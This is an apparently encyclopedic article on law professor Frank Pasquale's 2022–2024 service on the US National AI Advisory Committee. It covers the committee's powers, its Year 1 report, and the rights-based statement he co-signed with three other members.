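# Frank Pasquale's service on the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee

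## The advisory committee and Pasquale's appointment in 2022

Frank Pasquale is an American law professor best known for his criticism of secret and unaccountable algorithms. In April 2022 the US Secretary of Commerce appointed him to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the President and the White House on AI. He was teaching at Brooklyn Law School at the time and has since moved to Cornell. The appointment was for three years, but he left in February 2024, according to the member list in NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025). While he served, the committee delivered its first report, and Pasquale and three other members added a statement calling the report's commitment to rights insufficient.

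### A committee that can only advise

Congress created NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of the yearly defense bill. The Act also set up the National AI Initiative, a program with four purposes: to keep the United States ahead in AI research, to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, to prepare the workforce, and to coordinate research among civilian, military and intelligence agencies. Civil rights are not among the four, although "trustworthy" could cover them. The White House's National AI Initiative Office coordinates the program.

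NAIAC advises the President and that office under its governing statute, the U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, provides the staff.

When Pasquale joined, the committee operated under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, signed in September 2021, which says it functions "solely as an advisory body". It cannot write regulations or give orders to agencies, and neither the law nor the charter requires the President to respond to its recommendations or follow them. Its one formal means of influence is a report, which it sends to the President and ten committees of Congress at least once every three years. Congress wanted the first report within a year of the law's enactment, but the committee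 still had no members when that deadline passed.

A NIST employee serving as the Designated Federal Officer approves every committee meeting and agenda, attends each meeting in full, and may adjourn it when the public interest calls for it. NIST budgeted about $300,000 a year for the committee, plus one and a half staff positions.

The committee is also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside advisers to the government. Under the Act, its meetings are generally open and the public can inspect its records, which makes it possible to follow Pasquale's service. Congress exempted NAIAC from the Act's automatic termination provision, so the committee has no built-in end date. The copy of its founding section in PolicyRisk's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* shows that the section was still law in April 2026.

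### What Congress asked it to advise on

The law lists thirteen subjects. Seven of them concern American competitiveness, the state of the science, or the way the government plans, funds and manages the Initiative. The one closest to Pasquale's own work is the twelfth, "accountability and legal rights". Congress spelled out three matters under that heading:

- oversight of AI systems, by regulation or by other means;
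- responsibility when an AI system violates an existing law;
- ways to balance "advancing innovation while protecting individual rights".

This gave any member who cared about rights a firm basis for raising them. It did not give rights priority, since the last item is about balancing them against innovation. The committee's tenth duty is to advise on whether the Initiative adequately addresses ethical, legal, safety and security issues.

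The committee advises on AI in job training, on the possible consequences of "technological displacement" (people losing jobs to machines), and on training for groups that face barriers to employment, including minorities, low-income people and people with disabilities. Under its duty on government operations, it advises on how the Initiative's resources could "streamline and enhance" areas such as health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure and disaster recovery. A member who wanted to ask whether an agency should let software decide a citizen's case would have had to do so under the accountability duty, since that question is not about streamlining.

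Congress required the committee's chair to set up a Law Enforcement Subcommittee to advise on bias (including police use of facial recognition), data security, the adoption of AI, and legal standards on privacy, civil rights and disability rights. Under the charter, the full committee had to deliberate on and adopt the subcommittee's recommendations before they could go to the President.

### The appointment of 14 April 2022

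NIST opened the search for members in September 2021 with the *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021) in the Federal Register. It had received 487 nominations by the 25 October deadline, according to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023). On 14 April 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce named 27 members. Their terms ran for three years, with a second term possible. Members were unpaid but could claim travel expenses.

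Twelve of the 27 members came from companies, including executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, NVIDIA, Salesforce and Anthropic, then a young AI developer. Seven came from universities, including Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell. The remaining eight included Amanda Ballantyne, who ran the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of labor unions; Janet Haven, who led Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology; and Victoria Espinel, who headed BSA, the software industry's trade association. Counting Espinel, people from industry held 13 of the 27 seats, one short of a majority, and organized labor held one.

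Axios' *Biden administration takes step forward on AI policy* (2022) described the appointments as the administration's first substantive step on AI policy. Don Graves, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, expected the committee's recommendations to become "building blocks for U.S. AI policy for decades to come", an ambitious hope for a body without powers.

The list gave Pasquale's affiliation as Brooklyn Law School. He and Daniel Ho of Stanford were the two law professors among the academics. Pasquale had previously served on a federal advisory committee, the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, from 2019 to 2021, and chaired its subcommittee on privacy, confidentiality and security, according to Singapore Management University's *Frank Pasquale*. Neither he nor Brooklyn Law School seems to have published a statement about the NAIAC appointment or what he hoped to do there.

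### Ethics rules, and how to read a member's public remarks

NAIAC's members were appointed for their own expertise, not as "Representatives", the charter's term for people who speak for a particular interest. Each served as a special government employee, a status in federal ethics law for people who do limited or occasional work for the government. Pasquale and the Google executive therefore did not formally represent their employers, Brooklyn Law School and Google.

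The status brought conflict-of-interest rules. As NAIAC set them out, a member could not take part in a federal matter in which the member, or the member's spouse, minor child, business partner, employer or prospective employer, had a financial interest. This ruled out both discussion and voting, unless an exception applied or officials granted a waiver. Before appointment, candidates went through a security and conflict review, filed a financial disclosure statement, and certified that they were not registered lobbyists or foreign agents. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), which dates from seven months after Pasquale left, adds explicit language on yearly disclosure forms and ethics training.

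These rules concern money and do not restrict members' opinions, so Pasquale, a professor with two books on the regulation of algorithms, was free to argue on the committee for the same things he had argued for outside it.

Members who mentioned their NAIAC seat while speaking for themselves had to add a disclaimer that the views were their own and not those of the committee, NIST, the Commerce Department, the President or several other named offices. If a newspaper had quoted Pasquale in 2023, with his NAIAC title, in favor of banning some use of AI, the quotation would be good evidence of his own view but no evidence of the committee's. This would be true even without the disclaimer, since he might have forgotten it or an editor might have cut it. The committee's positions are in the texts it adopted, because it could act only with a quorum, roughly half of the members who had no conflict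 of interest in the matter.

NAIAC described its first report as the consensus of the full committee but said it did not necessarily reflect every member's complete opinion. Pasquale's name on the membership page therefore does not show that he favored every recommendation or wrote any of them.

### What Pasquale had argued before he joined

His published work is the best guide to the views he brought to the committee. Three texts matter most. The earliest and most lawyerly, *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014), written with fellow law professor Danielle Citron, examined the automated scores that companies use to rank people as borrowers, job applicants, tenants and customers. A low score can keep someone from getting a loan, a job, a home or insurance, yet the person usually cannot see how the company calculated it. Credit was the only area with real regulation, and Citron and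 Pasquale argued that even there the law dealt with the accuracy of a person's credit history but ignored how companies turned that history into a score.

Their remedy came from due process, the American legal tradition that the state must follow fair procedures before it takes something important from a person. They proposed that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals should get "meaningful opportunities to challenge adverse decisions" based on scores that miscategorize them. If a screening program wrongly marked a tenant as unreliable, a regulator could examine the program and the tenant could contest the result. Both safeguards are needed because an appeal leaves the faulty program running, and a program that passes a regulator's test may be accurate on average but still wrong about this tenant. Without such protections, Citron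 and Pasquale warned, scoring systems could "launder" biased and arbitrary data into scores that look objective.

Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) extended the complaint about scores to secrecy in general. It covers reputation, search engines and finance, and its subtitle refers to "the secret algorithms that control money and information". In *Humanizing Automation*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman summarized the book's argument that secret databases and little-known algorithms invade privacy, lower people's credit ratings, and lead to unfair or biased decisions. One of Shneiderman's examples is parole, where a decision may keep someone in prison. The example shows that the argument applies to government as well as business, so it bears on what a committee advising the President might say about the government's own use of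 AI.

*New Laws of Robotics* (2020) turned from secrecy to work. The title alludes to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose famous laws were commands for robots to obey. Pasquale thought those too blunt to apply. Self-driving cars might prevent thousands of deaths a year and also put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work, he noted in Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws of Robotics*, and Asimov's laws do not settle whether a government may slow them down for the drivers' sake. His own four laws address the people who build robots. He stated them in an interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger, Brooklyn Law School's *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021):

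1. Robotic systems and AI "should complement professionals, not replace them". Pasquale's own example is medicine. Patients should hope for a doctor who understands AI and takes good advice from it, he told the news agency AFP in The Jakarta Post's *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019), but "ultimately it's a doctor's decision".
2. They "should not counterfeit humanity". Shneiderman read this as a direct attack on the makers of humanlike social robots.
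3. They "should not intensify zero-sum arms races", meaning contests in which one side can gain only what another loses. Two armies that keep buying robots to match each other are the plainest case.
4. They "must always indicate the identity of their creators, controllers, and owners". If a bank's software turned down a loan, for instance, the applicant could find out who had built the program and who was running it.

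The law on identity continues the earlier work, because nobody can challenge a decision without knowing whom to challenge. The law on professionals is more contentious. Shneiderman contrasted it with a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. He replied in Brooklyn Law School's copy of *Humanizing Automation* (2021) that radiologists do much more than search for tumors. That may be true, but Pasquale's law is harder to defend if Hinton is right about the scans and giving doctors the final say makes some diagnoses worse. Pasquale's answer rests partly on the value of meaningful work, which he held matters to people's self-worth and to the governance of communities. This takes him further than the committee's duty on the workforce, which is to study displacement, with training as a response, because he wanted policy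 to steer what people build in the first place.

### Two federal documents from his first year

The two texts that later framed the committee's argument about rights were published after Pasquale joined. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document on the protections people should have from automated systems. It covers safe and effective systems, data privacy, notice and explanation, access to a human alternative, and protection from algorithmic discrimination, which means unjustified worse treatment by an automated system because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had ordered. It gives voluntary guidance on how organizations can find and reduce the risks of their AI systems, from design through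 use.

The Framework and the Blueprint overlap a good deal, as both cover privacy, explanation and the control of harmful bias. But the Framework is written for organizations that want to manage the risks of the systems they run, while the Blueprint sets out what is owed to the people those systems affect. *The Scored Society* had also focused on the people affected eight years earlier, with a right to contest a score.

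## The committee's first year and its report of May 2023

In its Year 1 report, NAIAC relied far more on the AI Risk Management Framework than on the Blueprint. Two of the report's 24 recommended actions are about getting more organizations to use the Framework, in the United States and abroad. None is about the Blueprint, though NAIAC named it as one of the tools that a new White House official should draw on. Pasquale served on two of the working groups that prepared the report, but not on the one that covered accountability, the subject closest to his scholarship.

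### How the committee wrote the report

The committee first met on 4 May 2022. MeriTalk reported that its chair, Miriam Vogel, who ran the nonprofit EqualAI, announced five working groups that day. Each member was to serve on two. The groups covered trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, American competitiveness, and international cooperation. The members had taken these subjects from the law, according to a committee speaker in a transcript published by Brookings (2023). The groups collected information, heard briefings from federal agencies and outside experts, and drafted text for the full committee to discuss.

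By its own count, NAIAC held three public meetings in its first year: the opening one, one at Stanford in October 2022, and one in North Carolina in February 2023. It met again on 25 April 2023 to discuss the final draft of its report. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Meeting* contains an official's prepared remarks for that day.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, supported the committee's mission but thought its process too closed. In October 2022 it complained that NAIAC had not posted its meeting records or the public comments it had received. The four comments for the October meeting went online afterwards. CAIDP also objected to a contract that NIST had announced in July 2022 with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization. The contract's tasks included drafting NAIAC's reports from the members' input,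 for the committee to review and approve. CAIDP wanted the members to justify this or write the report themselves. NAIAC presented the report as a consensus and credited its content to the five working groups.

All this makes it very hard to trace a recommendation to Pasquale. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list of committee documents, does not include minutes, which must be requested by email. He may speak in the recordings of public meetings, but the committee's published documents attribute no remark at a meeting to him, though they do record where he served within the committee.

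Pasquale served on the workforce group, led by Trooper Sanders of the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust, and the international cooperation group, led by Keith Strier of NVIDIA. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO served on the same two groups. Janet Haven and Liz O'Sullivan, who later signed the joint statement on rights with Pasquale and Ballantyne, both served on the groups for trustworthy AI and for research. Victoria Espinel of the software trade association chaired the trustworthy AI group, which took on the committee's duties on ethics, accountability and legal rights. Its eleven members included a law professor, Daniel Ho.

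Eleven of the 24 actions come under the two themes that match Pasquale's groups, with six on the workforce and five on international cooperation. The match is approximate because NAIAC did not record which group drafted each action and the competitiveness group had no theme of its own.

NIST announced the report on 22 June 2023 in *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. NIST spokesperson Rich Press said in Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023) that it was up to the President and the National AI Initiative Office to decide how to apply the recommendations.

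### Labor data, gig workers and federal training

The first workforce action concerns labor market data. The Department of Labor and the states collect this data largely through surveys, which describe the national economy well but are too slow and too coarse to be much use locally. If a warehouse brings in robots and lays off half its staff, those workers cannot learn from national figures which skills nearby employers want. NAIAC wanted the department to produce data detailed enough to show this in near real time, and expected AI tools to turn the data into advice for workers and employers.

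Such detailed data could also hurt the people it describes, for instance if an employer used it to find out which of its staff had been retraining for other jobs. NAIAC therefore asked the department to adopt the rule that binds the Census Bureau, under which the information may be used only for statistics and no publication may identify a person or business.

The committee also wanted the department to study gig workers, who take paid tasks one at a time, often through an app. It asked for research on how the work affects their health and well-being, their exposure to harm from technology, the new opportunities open to them, and whether better data would help them. It also asked for attention to worker classification, meaning whether a company treats someone as an employee or an independent contractor. These requests were all for research and would not immediately change what companies may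 do to gig workers.

The other five workforce actions come under the heading of an "AI-capable" federal workforce. One federal agency alone had more than 2,000 open positions that called for digital skills in 2021. NAIAC's largest proposal was a degree-granting academy on the model of the military ones, with a first class of about 500 students who would repay their education with five years of government service. An earlier commission on AI and national security had already recommended such an academy. NAIAC added that students should learn public administration and the social side of technology as well as engineering. It also proposed:

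- new career tracks in AI for civil servants, including posts for AI ethicists;
- training for people already in government jobs;
- a reserve corps of outside experts who would work for agencies up to 38 days a year;
- lower immigration barriers for foreign technologists.

At the October 2022 meeting, the committee had heard a panel on the workforce with Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers; Karen Levy, a Cornell scholar who has written about the surveillance of truck drivers; and Daniel Chasen of the HR Policy Association. They discussed how AI affects professions such as nursing and teaching. According to NAIAC's summary, the panel stressed that leaders need to include workers' voices when they adopt and use technology. None of the six workforce actions gives workers a voice in those decisions.

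These actions partly agree with Pasquale's rule that AI should complement professionals and not replace them, though NAIAC did not make the comparison itself. A civil servant who understands AI can weigh a program's advice before acting on it, which is what Pasquale hoped for from doctors. But his rule is about what people build and buy. It favors software that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse over software meant to let a hospital employ fewer nurses. The labor data action applies only after the hospital has chosen, when it would help nurses who lost their jobs "rebound from job displacement". The committee came closer to his concern when it advised federal agencies to begin each potential use of AI by asking whether AI is the right solution at all. That advice, part of the trustworthy AI theme, would not apply to a private hospital.

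### Taking the Framework abroad

The international group's remit was to align American policy and standards with those of allies and to look for ways to lower trade barriers. Its most relevant action here was on spreading the AI Risk Management Framework. NAIAC asked for money so that NIST, together with the State Department, could pay for official translations, hold workshops at international bodies and give technical help to foreign governments. NIST had already done much the same with its Cybersecurity Framework.

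The reasoning was partly commercial. If regulators in Paris and Tokyo think about AI risk in the same terms as NIST, an American company can prepare for their rules without starting again in each country. The European Union was then still negotiating its AI Act, which would bind companies that sell there. The Framework is voluntary, so translating it would give foreign governments a shared vocabulary for risk and leave them to decide whether to give it legal force.

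In the remaining four actions, NAIAC recommended deepening alliances, possibly through an AI summit; forming a coalition on AI and climate; giving more money to the State Department's new technology offices; and creating an international AI research institute. It wanted Congress to provide at least $60 million over five years for the institute. Pasquale had written against zero-sum arms races, and shared research fits that view, although NAIAC also spoke of keeping America's "competitive edge".

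### Who would be in charge of the government's AI

The proposals most relevant to accountability are in the trustworthy AI theme, which has ten of the 24 actions. NAIAC recommended that the President order at least three agencies to try the Framework and report within a year on difficulties, benefits and whether more agencies should use it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the White House, or another suitable body would then review the results. Other agencies would only be encouraged to use the Framework. For private companies, NAIAC suggested training, purchasing rules and conditions on federal funding. The last two could have real force because a company that wants a government contract has to accept its terms.

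The committee also found that the National AI Initiative Office had too few staff to do the work the law gave it. The office had had no director since August 2022 and had run for most of its existence on the equivalent of three full-time staff. NAIAC asked for at least six. It proposed a permanent Chief Responsible AI Officer, in that office or in OMB, to see that agencies follow the government's existing principles on trustworthy AI. It also recommended a council of senior officials, perhaps under the Vice President, that would treat civil rights, the economy and national security as equally important.

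NAIAC proposed that every department or agency below the White House have a senior official for AI. A 2020 executive order already required agencies to name someone to coordinate this work, but they could give the job to junior staff. The proposed official would have the authority to decide whether an AI tool was appropriate to adopt. If a benefits agency wanted software that flags claimants for fraud, for example, the official could refuse it before the agency signed a contract. The official would also oversee any tool they approved, and NAIAC wanted the agency's evaluation to include ways to report harms and put them right.

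In the report's introduction, the committee listed among its "core beliefs" that people deserve to know when a decision about them is automated and should always have some recourse, such as human intervention. None of the actions the report recommends would turn that belief into an enforceable right.

### How many agencies had followed existing orders

NAIAC had good reason to worry that agencies would not carry out orders. Its figures came from a paper by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and committee member Daniel Ho on whether agencies were complying with two executive orders.

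The first order, from 2019, required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans on how they would regulate AI. Lawrence, Cui and Ho counted 40 agencies that have Cabinet rank or are independent regulators by law. Of these, 36 (90 percent) had published no plan. The exceptions were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, and the Environmental Protection Agency.

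The second order, from 2020, requires each agency to publish an AI use case inventory, a list of the ways it uses AI. About 80 percent of the 220 agencies that the order might cover had published nothing, but many of those may have had no AI to report, and the order does not make clear whether such agencies must publish a notice saying so. A fairer test is the 23 large agencies already known to have a significant use of AI in 2020. Thirteen of them (56.5 percent) had published no inventory. NAIAC called this the most conservative measurement, and it is still a poor result for an order that asks agencies only to describe what they are doing. Without the inventory, a person whom an agency's software has treated badly may never learn that the software exists.

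### Civil rights enforcement and a biased hiring program

Discrimination law already applies to AI. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, had warned employers that using hiring software can violate disability law. The Justice Department had also filed a statement of interest in a housing case about programs alleged to discriminate against Black and Hispanic rental applicants. Such a statement gives the government's view without making it a party to the case. NAIAC saw enforcement as the difficulty, because neither the victims nor the agencies can usually see how a company's program works.

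The committee made three suggestions. It backed the Justice Department's request for at least $4.45 million more to enforce civil rights law against AI. The department had one attorney listed for this program and wanted 24 full-time staff, 15 of them attorneys. NAIAC also urged civil rights agencies to bring in technologists through fellowships and temporary transfers. Third, it asked the government to determine whether the department's power to make companies hand over documents before a lawsuit, which it has in antitrust and fraud cases, would also help in cases of algorithmic discrimination. It did not go as far as asking Congress to grant that power.

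The EEOC already has the power to demand information from employers. In an appendix, NAIAC listed the laws that grant this power. Together they cover discrimination based on age, race, religion, sex, national origin, disability and genetic information.

In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses a program to score applicants for warehouse jobs. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the program selects 300 of the men and 180 of the women for interviews, so women get through at three-fifths the rate of men. The program has no data on applicants' sex, but it deducts points for gaps in employment, and more of the women have gaps because they stopped work to raise children.

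A woman who gets a rejection email knows none of this. She would struggle to sue, since courts expect a plausible account of how the discrimination happened, and the facts are in the retailer's computers. She can complain to the EEOC, however, and the EEOC can issue a subpoena under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers sex discrimination. It would ask for:

1. the data that the developers used to build the program;
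2. the factors in the score, including any that could stand in for sex, such as employment gaps;
3. the scores and outcomes for all 2,000 applicants.

EEOC staff would see the difference between 30 percent and 18 percent in the outcomes. They could identify the likely cause from the list of factors and check it by scoring the same applicants again without the penalty for gaps. If women then reached interviews at nearly the same rate as men, the EEOC would have a specific practice to challenge. The retailer might reply that people with gaps tend to quit sooner, and the staff would have to test that claim against the retailer's records.

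A lawyer can write the subpoena, but the later steps need a statistician, someone who can run the program, and preferably a social scientist who knows why women's work histories differ from men's. If the retailer bought the program from another company, the retailer may not be able to explain the score, and the investigators would also need the developer's help.

The case resembles Citron and Pasquale's 2014 proposal that regulators test scoring systems for fairness, although nothing connects Pasquale to the drafting of this action. NAIAC did not estimate how many people the EEOC would need for such work. The report's nearest comparison is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's plan to hire 25 technologists to support its supervision and enforcement. The committee recommended more resources for civil rights agencies, but the $4.45 million was for the Justice Department alone.

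## The statement on rights by Pasquale and three other members

Pasquale set out what he wanted from the committee most clearly in a statement of about 500 words that he signed with Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan and Amanda Ballantyne. The four welcomed many of the Year 1 report's recommendations but wanted the committee to build its work on people's rights. NAIAC printed the statement at the back of the report among the "member perspectives", seven texts by ten of the 26 members. It is the only joint text of the seven and the only one that criticizes the report.

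Before she led Data & Society, Haven spent more than a decade at the Open Society Foundations, where she oversaw grants on technology and civil society. O'Sullivan was chief executive of Vera, a company with a platform for managing algorithmic risks, and had been the first technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project in New York. Ballantyne, a lawyer, worked at the AFL-CIO on the effects of software used to hire, track and manage workers.

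Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) released *Member Perspective* on 24 April 2023, the day before the committee discussed its final draft. They wrote as individuals and included a long disclaimer listing the offices they did not speak for, including the President and the Attorney General. Neither version of the text shows who wrote which sentence. Pasquale's signature is good evidence that he agreed with the statement, but it is no evidence that he wrote any particular phrase.

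### Why citing the Blueprint was not enough

The four thought the report's recommendations would meet immediate needs in federal AI policy, but objected that the challenges are "not only immediate and tactical". Two days later, in a panel discussion transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023), Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS described the workforce proposals he had worked on as "tactical things that government can do" and as a necessary first step. He expected the committee to get more precise later, while the four wanted it to settle its core values first.

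Their reason was that advice about one kind of program dates quickly as technology changes, so the committee needed values that would still apply to the next kind. For example, a rule that people may learn why a lender rejected them works as well for a chatbot as for an old-fashioned credit score. A rights-based framework can supply such values because it starts from what people have a right to expect and bases the requirements for AI systems on that. The four wrote that they had "advocated to anchor" the committee's work in such a framework, like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They had evidently raised the idea before the report came out and failed to persuade their colleagues.

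The report mentioned the Blueprint, but the four called the mention "insufficient". That seems fair, although the committee took more from the Blueprint than its few references suggest. The "core beliefs" in NAIAC's introduction cover the Blueprint's five principles in the same order, without naming it. A footnote also lists the Blueprint among the sources of the principles that the proposed Chief Responsible AI Officer would carry out across the agencies. But the committee took its definition of "trustworthy AI" from the AI Risk Management Framework, and a commitment that depends on a footnote about a post that did not yet exist is easy to drop.

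### The seven requests

The four wanted the committee to commit itself to a "people-first, rights-respecting American AI strategy" that puts civil and human rights above "corporate concerns". This goes further than the law that created NAIAC, which requires advice on balancing innovation against individual rights. Haven's institute, Data & Society (2023), gave one idea of such a strategy that July, when it urged the White House to reject a laissez-faire approach and intervene directly so that companies develop AI for the public good. Pasquale may not have shared this position.

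They also wanted Congress to legislate, starting with comprehensive data privacy protections for citizens and non-citizens. They wrote that AI companies had amassed an "immense concentration of money, data, compute, and talent" and that there was already overwhelming evidence of "societal impacts and harms". The April draft had only "societal impact", a weaker claim, since an impact can be good. The four approved of the past year's agency actions and executive orders but thought the situation required more. They did not explain why, but one likely reason is that an executive order mainly binds federal agencies and the next President can cancel it, whereas a privacy law could bind companies directly and would last until Congress repealed it.

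Haven later argued for legislation at greater length in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023). She told senators that laws against present harms would also help the country deal with future ones, because mandatory testing and reporting would reveal new dangers. She wanted Congress to secure the option of not using AI at all, for instance where a system might arbitrarily deny people housing or decent elder care.

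The four asked for "participatory, public interest audits and impact assessments" with mechanisms for mitigating and redressing harm. They did not define these terms, and usage varies. An organization usually does an impact assessment before adopting a system, to work out whom it could hurt, how badly, and whether to go ahead. An audit examines an existing system against some standard, and it is more credible if the auditor is independent of the people who built the system. Redress is what the injured person gets, such as a corrected decision or compensation.

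Suppose a state plans to use software to decide how many hours of home care each disabled resident receives. The impact assessment would cover what happens to someone who gets too few hours and how that person could appeal. If the state goes ahead, an auditor could send nurses to 500 residents a year later and compare their assessments with the program's results. The nurses might find that 40 residents had too little care because the program did not account for dementia. Correcting the program would be mitigation and would help everyone the state assessed from then on. But the 40 would still have gone a year without the help they needed, and repaying them for care they had bought themselves would be redress. If the process were participatory, residents and their families would help decide what to look for and might raise dementia at the start.

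NAIAC had already advised federal agencies to include redress when they evaluate their own AI. The four members did not limit their request to federal agencies, so it would also cover a private landlord or hospital.

The committee's chair and vice chair acknowledged to the President in their covering letter that the report did not address criminal justice, a "critical area" that the law had assigned to the Law Enforcement Subcommittee. The chair had approved the subcommittee's creation in May 2022, but it had no members until April 2023. Pasquale and the three other members wanted it to convene "immediately".

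They asked for new protections for workers whom algorithms hire, fire, monitor and manage, particularly in low-wage and precarious jobs. A delivery driver, for example, might lose his account because an app rated him too slow. The report's workforce actions would produce research and better labor data, but no new protections for such a driver. Pasquale and Ballantyne had both served on the workforce group, so they were pointing out a gap in their own group's subject.

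The four also wanted the committee to investigate AI that seems human and AI that people do not notice, but they requested nothing beyond study of these systems. They named care work, education, access to health care, public benefits and housing as areas where vulnerable groups may suffer most. A nursing home resident may come to trust a companion chatbot too much, and someone applying for an apartment may never learn that a program ranked the application.

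Their remaining request was for the committee to deliberate more in public. They said that members held "a range of views on AI governance" and that the public deserved to see the differences, assess them and join in. By March 2023 the committee had received only 51 public comments. The four believed that more public deliberation would help members who wanted "meaningful action" bring human and civil rights, including workers' rights, into later reports.

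### How close the statement is to Pasquale's own work

Several of these requests resemble Pasquale's earlier writing. Audits with redress are close to his 2014 proposal with Citron for testing and contesting scores. *The Black Box Society* was about hidden systems, and the concern about human-like AI fits his rule that robots should not counterfeit humanity.

Other parts of the statement are at least as close to his co-signers' work as to his own. Ballantyne specialized in algorithmic management, O'Sullivan had worked against surveillance, and Haven had pressed senators for impact assessments and public participation. Two of Pasquale's four laws, on complementing professionals and on avoiding arms races, have no counterpart in the statement. The statement is best read as a platform that all four could support.

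### Rights or risk management

Four members from industry took a different approach in their own perspectives. Victoria Espinel, of the software trade association, wrote that the success of AI products would depend on public trust, and recommended the AI Risk Management Framework as a way to earn it. Christina Montgomery of IBM wrote that her company supported a "risk-based approach" to regulation that balances AI's potential against its dangers. Sayan Chakraborty of Workday, which sells personnel software, wanted "balanced frameworks" that build trust and leave room for innovation. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that "you can't manage what you can't measure", and saw much of the report as an effort to make AI easier to measure.

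None of the four opposed rights. Montgomery wrote that companies must sometimes ask whether to build a technology at all, which is close to Haven's point about not using AI. An auditor would need Clark's measurements. The disagreement is over how to decide a hard case. If software flags 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claimants for fraud and 50 of those flagged are innocent, an agency that manages risk may weigh the 50 mistakes against the money it saves and accept the error rate. On a rights-based view, each of the 50 must get an explanation and a fair chance to contest the decision, however much the agency saves.

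Pasquale and his co-signers developed this argument in September 2023, when they formed a NAIAC working group on the subject. *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under the Framework, an organization should stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, but it has to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. The four concluded that the government must protect civil rights when it makes these choices. Their paper was a non-decisional document, so it explained the problem without making a formal recommendation.

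This argument is better than the one in the April statement because Haven and colleagues accepted the Framework and identified what it leaves open. But the paper is narrower in one respect, because it traces civil rights to national citizenship, beginning with the Civil Rights Act of 1866, and describes equal protection and due process as guarantees to citizens. The Fourteenth Amendment, which they quoted in a footnote, gives both to "any person", and in April they had asked for protection for non-citizens too.

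A government can combine the two approaches by setting minimum protections and letting agencies manage the remaining risks. In *Response to OMB’s Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum*, Friedler and Chen (2023) praised draft federal rules of this kind. Under the draft, certain uses of AI were presumed to affect people's rights, and an agency would have to follow minimum practices before using such a system.

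There was little dispute over the values. In *Remarks of Alexandra Givens before the National AI Advisory Committee* (2023), Givens, who spoke for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, was disappointed that the committee had not endorsed the Blueprint more directly, but she found the Blueprint's values "closely aligned" with the Framework's. She wanted the White House to adopt them as formal policy across the administration. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed an executive order requiring agencies to apply the Blueprint to their own AI, and quoted the four members in support. The four had asked the committee for a framework "like" the Blueprint, but had not asked the President to make the Blueprint binding.

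### Objections

Only one of the statement's seven requests names Congress. The committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, said at the Brookings event that, on a strict reading of the law, the committee's audience was the President and the White House. But NAIAC wrote in its introduction to the report that it was also for members of Congress, and several of the report's own actions need money from Congress.

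A defender of the report could add that it already dealt with civil rights. It called for more enforcement funding, told agencies to plan how to advance civil rights, and proposed a White House council with civil rights as one of three equal concerns. The four did not answer this point in detail, but they could have replied that discrimination law helps people whom a program treats worse because of their race, sex or disability, but does little for someone whom a program rejects because of a clerical error or whose personal data a company sells.

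The objection that rights can conflict is harder to answer, and neither the four nor the other members raised it in the report. To find out whether hiring software puts Black applicants at a disadvantage, an auditor needs to know the applicants' race, and a strict privacy law might stop the employer from collecting it. The statement puts rights above corporate concerns but offers no guidance on what to do when two rights conflict. In this case, Congress could allow employers to collect such data only for audits, much as NAIAC wanted the Labor Department to use its workforce data only for statistics.

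Consensus also has value. A President may pay more attention to advice that executives from Google and Amazon support along with a union official, and a committee that publishes its disagreements could lose that advantage. The four members answered that the public deserved to see where members differed. They had also accepted the consensus report and added their objections to it, so the committee could reach agreement and still be open about its differences. Without their statement, a reader of the report could not have known that any member had proposed a rights-based framework.

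## What became of the four members' requests, 2023 to 2026

While Pasquale was still a member, the committee turned the four members' argument about risk tolerance into a formal recommendation. It also began to hold far more public meetings, and its Law Enforcement Subcommittee started work. In 2024 the Biden administration gave federal agencies rules on AI that resemble some of what the four had requested, although the evidence that their requests influenced the rules is weak. The Trump administration replaced the rules in 2025 but kept part of them.

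### Pasquale's departure in February 2024

According to NAIAC's online member list as of January 2025, Pasquale served from April 2022 to February 2024, about 22 months of a three-year term. The list gives no reason for his departure. Sayan Chakraborty of Workday had left a month earlier, and the other original members on the list, including Haven, O'Sullivan and Ballantyne, had terms running to April 2025. A committee recommendation dated February 2024 does not list Pasquale as a member. NAIAC's publications after that month are evidence of how the requests fared, but not of his own views.

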